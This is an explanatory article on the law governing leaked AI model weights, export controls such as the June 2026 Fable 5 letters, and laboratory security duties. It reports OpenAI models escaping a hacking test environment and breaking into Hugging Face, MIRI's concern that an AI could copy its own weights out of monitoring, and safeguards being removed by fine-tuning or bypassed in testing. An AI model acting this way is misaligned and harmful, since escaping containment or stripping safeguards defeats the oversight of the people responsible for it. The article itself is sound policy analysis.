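# Legal limits on leaking AI model weights, and protection for laboratory employees who disclose risks

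## What can leak from an AI laboratory

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta build AI models in laboratories that keep much of their work private. Some of it gets out anyway, which raises two legal disputes. The first is about model weights, the learned numbers that define a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer, and some researchers and politicians want the law to restrict who may pass copies on. The second is about employees, who may know of a failed safety test, an accident or a broken promise, and who may lose their jobs for telling anyone. People confuse the two disputes because they use the word "leak" for nearly everything that leaves a laboratory. Strictly, to leak is to pass non-public material out of a laboratory without its permission, whatever the motive.

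### Model weights

To run a language model, a program turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the model's weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights are random before training. Training runs the same calculation on a very large body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions, so the weights hold what the model learns.

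A modern model has billions of weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The largest version of Meta's 2023 LLaMA had about 65 billion. At two bytes per weight, a common format, the file is roughly 130 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary external drive.

Training is the expensive part, and someone who has the finished weights file can run the model without the training data or the developer's staff. They need only software that performs the calculation, some of which is free, and enough computing power. A good home computer can run a small model, but the largest models need racks of specialised chips.

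Most users never handle the weights. They type into a website or an app, and the developer's computers run the model and send back an answer. This lets the developer watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. If a model is open-weight, meaning its developer has deliberately published the weights for download, users can run it on their own machines. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that such a model is a helper "you just get to take home". Anyone who holds the weights can also retrain the model and cheaply remove its safeguards.

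A developer cannot recall published model weights. Copying leaves the original in place, and each copy works as well as the original and runs without contacting the developer, who therefore cannot disable it. File-sharing systems such as BitTorrent make removal harder because each downloader's computer passes pieces of the file to others, and there is no central server to shut down. A court can order a website to delete the file, but it cannot find every copy on a private drive.

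MIRI's *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), a submission from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley to the US Department of Commerce, describes two protections that researchers have explored for models whose weights get out. Hardware-specific models would run only on certain restricted chips, so a leaked file would be useless without them. "Self-destructing" models resist retraining for specified tasks, which might make it safer to release a model that lacks dangerous abilities, though not one that already has them. A developer would have to build in either protection before the weights got out, and MIRI concluded that without such protections there is "likely no way" to regain control.

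A leaked copy of a model's weights will keep working indefinitely, but it will probably lose value as newer models overtake it. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time, and few models hold that position for long.

### How LLaMA's weights reached the public

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 as a family of four models, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Academics and people in government, civil society and industrial laboratories could apply for access, which Meta granted case by case under a licence that covered only non-commercial research.

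A week later, on Friday 3 March, somebody put the weights on BitTorrent, and a link appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link spread quickly, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Somebody also filed a request to add the torrent link to Meta's own page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In benchmark tests LLaMA matched or beat much larger models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, and CyberScoop called it the most powerful language model then available to the public.

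Meta did not deny the leak. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes its spokesperson as saying that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defending the policy of sharing with researchers. The company sent takedown requests. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, removed copies, and later that month GitHub took down a script that fetched the weights from another server. These removals did not affect the copies that people had already downloaded. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software for running the model locally.

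Early on, one researcher had LLaMA imitate Star Trek characters, and other people used it to write Tinder profiles and conversations. Hawley (2023) and his fellow senator Richard Blumenthal mentioned the Tinder use in a June letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. The senators put the word "leak" in quotation marks. They complained that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread, given how lightly it had protected the file, and that the company seemed not to have meaningfully assessed the risk beforehand.

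In *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, Ladish similarly told Filan that if a company gives access to thousands of researchers, "it seems pretty likely that someone will leak it". Ladish helped build Anthropic's information security team and now directs Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities. Sending a file to many strangers, with a licence as the main barrier, is close to publishing it.

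Critics of open release feared at the time that bad actors would manipulate the model, while Fortune (2023) noted that advocates of open research expected the leak to push developers to establish safeguards. Meta moved towards openness in July 2023, when it published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, and allowed many commercial uses.

The next confirmed weight leak was of an old model that the French company Mistral had retrained from Llama 2. On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted it on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Observers wondered whether the name stood for "Mistral quantized". (Quantising a model means replacing its long numbers with shorter ones, so that it runs on weaker machines.) Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that the model was Mistral's and said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had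 leaked it. On one benchmark it came near GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Mensch seems not to have asked for its removal; according to VentureBeat, he left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution".

In both cases, the developer had given the file to outsiders before it leaked. Tighter security on the laboratory's own servers would not have stopped the customer's employee, and probably would not have stopped whoever shared LLaMA.

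Neither case is a clear example of a frontier model leaking. LLaMA came close to the best models of its day, but Meta had chosen to distribute it, and Mensch described his company's model as an old one. For 2025 and 2026, no public report confirms that the weights of a frontier model leaked from any laboratory. A leak could have gone unreported, since a competent thief would not announce a success and a company might not notice the loss or might prefer to keep quiet about it. Arguments about leaks of frontier weights have no confirmed precedent to draw on, and the evidence from LLaMA and Mistral applies only in part.

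### Other material that laboratories hold

Weights are the most dramatic thing a laboratory can lose, but the incidents that did become public in 2025 and 2026 concerned other material.

**Capability information** consists of facts that help others build a comparable model, such as training methods, code and data. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 500 confidential files to his personal cloud account in 2022 and 2023. The files covered the chips, networking and software that Google uses to join thousands of processors into a machine for training large models, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. Ding meanwhile founded a company in China, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that the indictment quoted a Zhisuan document's comment on Google's computing platform: "we just need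 to replicate and upgrade it". A jury convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets, which are commercially valuable information that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret.

Files like these help a company or state that already has money, engineers and chips, but are of little use to a lone hobbyist. The benefit can outlast any single model, because the recipient learns how to build the next one.

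A rival can also copy a model's abilities without obtaining any file, by training another model on its outputs. This is called distillation. US security agencies warned in September 2026 that six China-based firms had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation is not a weight leak, because the rival collects answers that the laboratory's own service sends out, so a law about weights alone would not cover it.

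**Safety information** consists of facts about a laboratory's risks and conduct, such as test results, incidents and broken commitments. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that "hundreds" of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons the previous summer. Its sources included current and former employees of the major laboratories (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the queries were about poisons.

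A legislator can use a report like that to decide whether to require monitoring, a biosecurity researcher can use it to check how good the chatbot's answers were, and a member of the public can use it to judge the company's assurances. Nobody can use it to run ChatGPT or build a rival. A would-be poisoner may learn from it that the chatbot is worth trying, which is a real harm, but a small one compared with handing over the model.

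**Personal and commercial information** includes customers' messages, login details, salaries, contracts and product plans. The American security firm Dragos tested how AI services treat such information. Between July and November 2026, it sent AI providers nearly two million requests containing secret web links and test logins, then watched for attempts to use them. A link sent to the Chinese developer MiniMax appeared weeks later in a workplace chat channel, and devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it, according to The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*.

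MiniMax replied that its security system had stored links and automatically opened some of them to check for threats, and that it found no evidence that customers' conversations reached third parties. This explains the automatic visits better than the chat channel. A fraudster could use such links to reach private files, and a competitor could read a customer's unreleased software. Dragos saw nothing similar when other companies ran MiniMax's models on their own machines. Avoiding such exposure is an ordinary commercial advantage of having the weights.

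A single document can contain both safety information and capability information. A report on a dangerous-capability test, for example, might include a result that the public ought to know and the method that produced the capability. An employee who passes on the whole report discloses both.

### Who let it out, and to whom

An authorised release is not a leak. The choice to publish Llama 2 was Meta's to make, and the only legal question is whether the state should limit that choice.

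AI laboratories can leak information by accident. Anthropic exposed about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging error, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). In a separate lapse, a default setting in its content management system made uploaded files public, exposing nearly 3,000 internal documents. They revealed an unreleased model that the company considered its most powerful to date, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning*. Security standards might prevent errors like a wrong default setting, which the threat of prison will do little to stop.

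Theft by an outsider is harder to document, because the victim and the seller both have reasons to mislead. In September 2026, code linked to Mistral was for sale. Mistral denied a fresh breach, and Amir (2026) observed in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* that the code looked a lot like what had leaked in May. Buyers and the public may not learn whether such material is new.

Insiders also steal, as Ding did. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that federal prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room. They allege that he wanted to record confidential conversations about the company's technology. MIRI has also raised the possibility that an AI system could copy its own weights to a place where nobody can monitor it, though in 2024 MIRI thought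 that the models of the time probably couldn't do this.

An employee may instead take material to the public, directly or through a journalist. Examples are the Wall Street Journal's sources at the laboratories, if they spoke without permission, and a hypothetical engineer who uploads a frontier model in protest. Both would probably break a confidentiality agreement, but the sources disclosed a fact about risk, whereas the engineer would release the model itself.

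An employee may also go to a regulator. Suppose an engineer tells a state attorney general that her company skipped a safety test it had publicly promised. Officials can then demand records and question managers, and the information need not reach anyone else. Such reports are hard to count because outsiders seldom hear of them. Her report is a protected disclosure if the law forbids her employer to punish her for it. That protection can depend on what she reported, to whom, and in which state or country she works.

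A ban broad enough to cover every leak would put this engineer in the same position as Ding. An equally broad right to leak in the public interest might protect someone who posts a frontier model on BitTorrent. Lawmakers therefore have to decide separately what the law should forbid people to pass on and which disclosures it should protect.

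## How the law treats a leak of model weights today

United States law has no specific offence of leaking model weights. After a leak, prosecutors and the developer would have to use laws that Congress wrote for trade secret theft, computer hacking and sensitive exports. Those laws cover an engineer who takes the weights fairly well, but they cover a website that hosts them poorly, and people who download them once they have spread hardly at all.

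### Trade secrets and economic espionage

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 provides the heaviest charges for taking a company's technology. The weights of a closed frontier model should qualify as a trade secret under the Act if the laboratory takes reasonable measures to protect them, because they are expensive to produce and would be very valuable to a rival.

To convict someone of ordinary trade secret theft, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly took, copied, sent or received the secret without authorisation. They must also prove that the defendant meant the secret to economically benefit someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that the theft would injure the owner. The maximum prison sentence is ten years. To convict someone of economic espionage, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or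 its agents, but they don't have to prove an economic motive. The maximum penalty is fifteen years in prison and a $5 million fine.

In an ordinary theft case, the secret must also relate to a product or service that the owner uses, or intends to use, in interstate or foreign commerce. In 2012 an appeals court overturned the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who had copied trading software from Goldman Sachs, because the bank used the software in-house and never meant to sell it. Congress amended the Act to its current wording later that year. Under the old wording, someone who stole a model that a laboratory used only for its own research might have had the same defence.

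In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who had copied the company's chip and networking files, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. He had pasted material from the files into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. Prosecutors proved his purpose partly by showing that he had founded a company in China and applied to a Chinese government talent programme, promising to help the country build computing infrastructure of international standard. He took no weights, but the Act's offences do not depend on whether the stolen material includes them.

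An engineer who uploads a frontier model in protest would be harder to convict than Ding. She knows the upload will injure her employer, but it is arguable whether she intends anyone's *economic* benefit. She may say she wanted the public to have the model, and a prosecutor may answer that every company running it for free would benefit economically. Suspecting that foreign governments would download the file along with everyone else would probably not be enough to convict her on the espionage charge. No court has applied these tests to leaked weights.

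Her employer could also sue her under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which does not require proof of an intent to benefit anyone. The company would have to show that she disclosed the secret without consent and knew, or had reason to know, that she was breaching a duty to keep it. A court can order her to stop and to pay damages, and can add up to twice the damages if she acted wilfully and maliciously. (The same Act gives immunity to people who report suspected crimes to officials in confidence.)

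People who receive a stolen secret can be liable too. A company that knowingly built a product on another laboratory's stolen weights would risk a lawsuit and perhaps a prosecution. The case against someone who downloads the file months later is weaker, because the weights may no longer be secret. An industry association had won a court order against Andrew Bunner, one of many people who reposted DeCSS, a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. A California appeals court reversed the order in 2004 because the code had by then spread so widely that the association had not shown it was still a secret. Later downloaders of a popular torrent could probably use the same defence, but the person who first posts a secret cannot, because he ended the secrecy himself.

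Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives a website that hosts the file a further defence, because it shields sites from most civil claims over what their users post. Intellectual property claims are an exception, but Congress specified in 2016 that its new trade secret law would not count as an intellectual property law for this purpose. A site like Hugging Face could therefore probably defeat a civil claim under that law over a user's upload. Section 230 gives no protection against federal criminal charges, so a site that knew a file was stolen and kept it up for profit would be taking a larger risk.

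Trade secret law does not require a laboratory to protect its weights, but a laboratory that protects them carelessly may lose trade secret protection. Meta would have faced this problem had it sued over LLaMA, because a defendant could have argued that Meta shared the file too widely to have made reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

### Computer misuse, contracts and copyright

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. An outsider who breaks into a laboratory's servers to take model weights commits this offence, but an insider who leaks them might not. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds authorised access only by entering parts of a system that are off limits to him. The case concerned a Georgia police sergeant who had searched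 a licence-plate database in exchange for money. He had broken department policy, but he had not violated the Act because he was entitled to use the database.

An engineer whose job includes access to the stored weights therefore probably does not violate this Act by copying them, even if company policy forbids it. She probably does violate it if she uses a colleague's login to reach them. A laboratory that denies most of its staff access to the weights improves its security and also brings more potential leakers within the Act. The Act does not cover people who download the weights from a torrent, because they never access the laboratory's computers.

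Confidentiality contracts cover an insider who had legitimate access. The laboratory can dismiss her, sue her and ask a court to stop further disclosure. Its contracts with customers and research partners work the same way, so Mistral could have sued the customer whose employee leaked its model. But a contract binds only its parties, so the laboratory has no contract claim against a stranger who finds the file on 4chan. Damages are also a weak remedy against an individual, since hardly any employee could repay the cost of training a frontier model.

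Companies have mostly responded to leaks by sending copyright takedown notices to the sites hosting the weights, as Meta did after the LLaMA leak. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a host that promptly removes material after receiving a notice is protected from liability for its users' infringement, so hosts have a strong reason to comply without checking whether the claim is sound. A claim to copyright in model weights may be unsound, because American copyright requires a human author and the weights are set by a calculation during training. No court appears to have decided whether anyone owns copyright in model weights, and a host that contested the claim might win.

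### Export control and published weights

Trade secret law protects the owner's interest, so the owner can give the secret away, but export controls can restrict a laboratory that wants to share its own model. Cremean (2026) describes export controls as federal rules on the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies through the Export Administration Regulations.

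An exporter must first check whether the regulations cover the item. If they do, she looks for it on a control list, where each entry has a code. Whether she needs a licence depends on the code, the destination country, the recipient and the recipient's intended use. Items without their own entry still need a licence for some destinations, such as embargoed countries, and for some military uses.

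Emailing controlled software to another country is an export. Revealing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States also counts as an export, called a "deemed export", unless that person is a permanent resident or has a protected status such as asylum. The rules apply to employees as well as companies. A wilful violation can bring twenty years in prison.

In January 2025, the Biden administration added an export-control entry for model weights, 4E091, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the entry covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country, and officials would have presumed refusal for all but a short list of allies (National Law Review, July 2026). The rule also extended American export law to the weights of models above the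 threshold that foreign data centres trained on chips of American origin.

BIS exempted models whose weights the developer had published. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight one, since a foreign buyer could download something better. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticised the first exemption for leaving most open development outside the controls. The result does look odd, because a developer would have needed a licence to send a large model to one company in Brazil but not to post it for the whole world.

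The exemption follows from the general principle that the regulations do not cover unclassified technology or software that someone has made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting on a public website is one of the listed ways to do this. Requiring a licence to send people something they can already download would achieve very little, and requiring one to publish raises free speech problems.

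It is unclear whether weights count as published if somebody leaks them without the owner's consent. The regulations do not mention consent. On a literal reading, a file that anyone can download from a public site is available to the public, whoever put it there. The government could argue that the laboratory's confidentiality terms still restrict sharing the weights further, and that a person should not be able to free an item from export controls by exporting it illegally. In 2015 the State Department, which runs a separate set of controls on weapons, proposed stating explicitly that material released without authorisation does not count as public, but it left that change out of its final rule the following year.

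Export law is probably best read to mean that the first upload can be an illegal export, because the weights were not yet public, but that people who later share a freely available copy commit no export offence. Otherwise a student could break the law by forwarding a file from a popular website without knowing where it came from. But no court appears to have ruled on this question for model weights, so a cautious company would avoid sharing a leaked copy.

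Courts never had a chance to rule on the January 2025 control on model weights. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and that month BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. BIS called this a rescission but left the text in the regulations. The National Law Review reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that BIS should have submitted the announcement to Congress as a rule.

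The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed both the 4E091 entry and the rule on foreign-made weights on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that both are gone. In the preamble to the new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS acknowledges that it never enforced the old one, so the episode offers no evidence on whether a licence requirement for weights would work.

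Unpublished American weights probably still fall under the general export rules as unlisted items. Sending them to an embargoed country, a company on a government blacklist or certain military users would need a licence. Some chip exports also carry conditions on weights. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200-class chips to China case by case, and one condition was that cloud companies promise not to transfer weights trained on those chips.

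### The June 2026 letters

The most forceful use of export control against an AI model so far did not involve a leak. In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit advanced models for voluntary government review. A few days later Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then reportedly told the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, about a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) in Fable 5. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify withdrawing them, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

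On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring it to obtain a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees, and the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

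Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS tells one company that a particular transaction needs a licence. The requirement takes effect without public notice or comment, whereas most export rules apply to everyone and appear in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. Commerce never published this letter; Bloomberg obtained it and printed it on 16 June.

The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on the legal site Mondaq (2026), identified two legal grounds in the letter. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

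Mayer Brown considered Commerce's action new in several ways. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology, or treated access to a model as an export. A user who types a question to Fable 5 never receives the weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that using software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access, and this suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked that power. Finally, Commerce had applied a regulation about particular countries to all foreigners. Mayer Brown accepted, however, that the models' reported ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them gave the fear of foreign military use a factual basis.

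The legal uncertainty goes beyond this one letter. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asked whether the supposed export was the weights, the act of answering or the capability itself. He also distinguished two tests for restricting a model and complained that the government had not openly chosen either. Under the first, officials could restrict a model only if it gives an adversary something that other available models do not, which was in effect Anthropic's position. Under the second, they could restrict any model with a dangerous capability. The second test is easier to apply and may catch a danger before it spreads, but nearly every frontier model has some capability that an official could call sensitive.

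The facts were also unclear. Hoefer noted that at least one security researcher who had seen the underlying work called it defensive research and rejected the word "jailbreak". A separate, single-source report suggested that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this concern with the company.

Legion LegalTech, a legal software company that used Fable 5 and had developers in Canada, soon sued to overturn the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June, calling the order "a significant new application of export control authorities", according to Duncan (2026) in the *Washington Post*. Kessler later told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

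In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. About 100 companies, federal agencies and national laboratories regained access. The exemptions did not cover Fable 5. On 30 June Commerce withdrew the controls on both models, but Lutnick warned that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate" if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments. Anthropic said it had added a safeguard that blocked the reported jailbreak. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions later that month, even though the formal control had ended.

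The episode took less than three weeks and ended before any court had ruled on Commerce's theory. BIS has since adopted something similar for chips in a rule published in November 2026, which requires a licence for advanced chips destined for data centres that provide large amounts of remote computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that supplying computing capacity was not covered, because the provider sends the user no hardware, software or technology.

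If access alone can be an export, an employee who gives a foreign friend a login to a controlled model might break export law without leaking a file. But the June order was effective only because Anthropic still held the weights and could turn the models off when Lutnick wrote to it. If the weights had been on BitTorrent, no single company could have cut off access.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after a developer publishes weights, but "only at the right chokepoints", meaning stages that a company or government can still control. The November rule creates a chokepoint for computing power and applies above 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip capacity, which is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A Chinese company that wanted to train a large model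 or serve millions of users through a foreign data centre would run into that limit. Someone who only wanted to run a stolen model for a small team probably wouldn't, since a few dozen H100s should be enough.

### Duties on laboratories to guard weights

Legislators have recently begun to regulate laboratories' security directly, which avoids most of these difficulties because the rules apply before anything leaks. Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Nee explains in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that, from 1 January 2027, the act requires large frontier developers to adopt cybersecurity safeguards that protect their weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access. California's 2025 law on frontier models is milder on this point. It requires large developers to publish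 a framework describing, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights.

Neither law makes it an offence to leak model weights or to download leaked ones. The Illinois duty might have made a difference in a case like LLaMA's, though it would not stop a developer from deliberately publishing its own model. The duty may also be short-lived. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal bill that would override state laws on AI model development for three years, and Lau and colleagues list Illinois's frontier safety law among those it would displace.

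Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on 29 September 2026. The bill would work through defense contracts. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that it would cover companies that hold or seek at least $100 million in Defense Department AI contracts and that have either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or used a model from a company that has spent that much. Those criteria describe the large laboratories and some firms that build on their models.

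These contractors would have to report how they vet staff, control access and prevent theft of weights, and recertify the information at least every 90 days. They would also have to report known or suspected espionage, theft and sabotage affecting their models. For anything that posed an acute national security risk, they would have 72 hours to notify the Pentagon, which would then have seven days to inform the House and Senate armed services committees. This would ensure that Congress learned of a theft, which nothing guarantees at present, though the public might still never hear of it. The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and has no legal force unless Congress passes it and the president signs it.

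S. 5601 would require reports about security, and its guidance on reducing insider threats would be voluntary. A contractor with poor security could apparently meet the reporting duty by describing that security accurately, although the Pentagon could then decline to buy from the contractor. The Illinois law goes further and requires the safeguards themselves.

### Whether publishing weights is itself illegal

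No federal law now bans the publication of model weights as such. The only export control entry that named them exempted published models, and BIS has deleted it. Meta can still publish its own weights, and a person who reposts an open-weight model within the terms of its licence faces no trade secret liability. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, some administration officials suggested in 2026 that they would impose export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones, and the industry campaigned against the idea. The November rule contains no such ban.

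A leaker could face charges under the Espionage Act of 1917 if the government had classified the model's weights, or if a defence agency held them as closely guarded national defence information. Those charges do not depend on anyone's commercial loss. None of the public leaks so far involved such a model. Commerce could also try to stop a laboratory from publishing by sending it another is-informed letter, but it would then have to defend both its reading of the export statute and a restriction on publication.

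The European Union regulates the laboratory more directly than American federal law does. Under its AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the equipment it runs on. The Act's preamble mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold of January 2025. The cybersecurity duty has applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that neglect it.

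European law treats the leaker much as American law does. A 2016 directive lets companies sue over stolen trade secrets, while criminal penalties vary by member state. The EU's export rules also exclude technology in the public domain, and the AI Act does not forbid developers from publishing weights. A developer that publishes a model with systemic risk must still assess and reduce the model's risks, but the Act places no comparable duty on a private person who only downloads a leaked copy.

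## The case for stronger legal limits on sharing weights

Supporters of stronger legal limits on sharing weights argue that a single bad release could do lasting damage. Nobody can undo the release, and anyone with a copy can remove the model's safeguards, without which some models could do grave harm. Supporters also argue that the laboratory would bear only part of that harm, so it has too little reason to guard its weights, and the law should give it more. These arguments justify a new law only if it would reduce leaks, which is the hardest part to show.

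Most of the argument applies to both leaks and deliberate publication, because a copy of the weights works the same however it got out. Most current proposals concern publication, since that is how nearly all freely available models reached the public.

### A release cannot be undone

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same for every copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If that model had had a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but the existing copies would have kept the fault.

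MIRI (2024) adds that nobody knows everything a model can do when it is released. People keep finding better prompts, attaching new tools and retraining models, and these improvements are hard to predict. A model that looked harmless in testing may therefore become dangerous later. Holding back a safe model by mistake is easier to correct than publishing a dangerous one, because the developer can't take back a model it has published.

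Published weights can't be recalled. This is a good reason to test models before publishing them, but a weaker reason to restrict models that pose little danger, since a harmless model doesn't need recalling and delaying its release has drawbacks too.

### Users can remove the safeguards

Developers usually train a hosted model to refuse harmful requests and run separate filters on its inputs and outputs. Someone who runs the weights on their own computers can leave out the filters. The trained refusals are part of the weights, but further training can change them.

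Several research groups showed in 2023 that a little extra training, called fine-tuning, could remove a model's refusals. MIRI cited three of their papers to the Commerce Department as evidence that anyone with the weights could do this at minimal cost. Casper and colleagues report that people have since fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

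The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that safeguards barely hindered its assessment of recent open-weight models' hacking skills. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past these refusals with little effort.

Developers could instead keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks. One method used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. Another team found that its version of filtering did not work on gpt-oss. Filtering may be even harder for hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

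Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the process burdensome. This part of the case for legal limits would be much weaker if developers made removing safeguards nearly as expensive as training a new model, but they do not seem close to that yet.

### What models can do without safeguards

The best public evidence about dangerous abilities concerns hacking. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot was about to publish. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

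Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, according to CAISI (2026). Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The most capable American models reached 28.5 steps on average, and the best two completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts. The testers had switched off those closed models' system-level safeguards, so their scores are a fair guide to what a leaked frontier model could do.

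The gap was wider on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The most serious outcome is running code of the attacker's choosing. The most capable models did this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did it on none.

These tests probably overstate the danger to a well-run company. The simulated network had no defenders, imposed no penalty for setting off alarms and contained a deliberately built route to the target. CAISI concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody had given it initial access, but many real organisations have such systems.

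An accident that same month gave more direct evidence about closed models. OpenAI models running with reduced refusals in an internal hacking test escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) uses the incident to argue that closed weights did not prevent an attack. But the incident also supports guarding weights, because a leak would let other people run similar models with no refusals at all, though they would still need a great deal of computing power to match what OpenAI's agents did.

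Criminals already use open-weight models. In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries, the journalists Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. That alone does not show that the attacks would have failed without the model.

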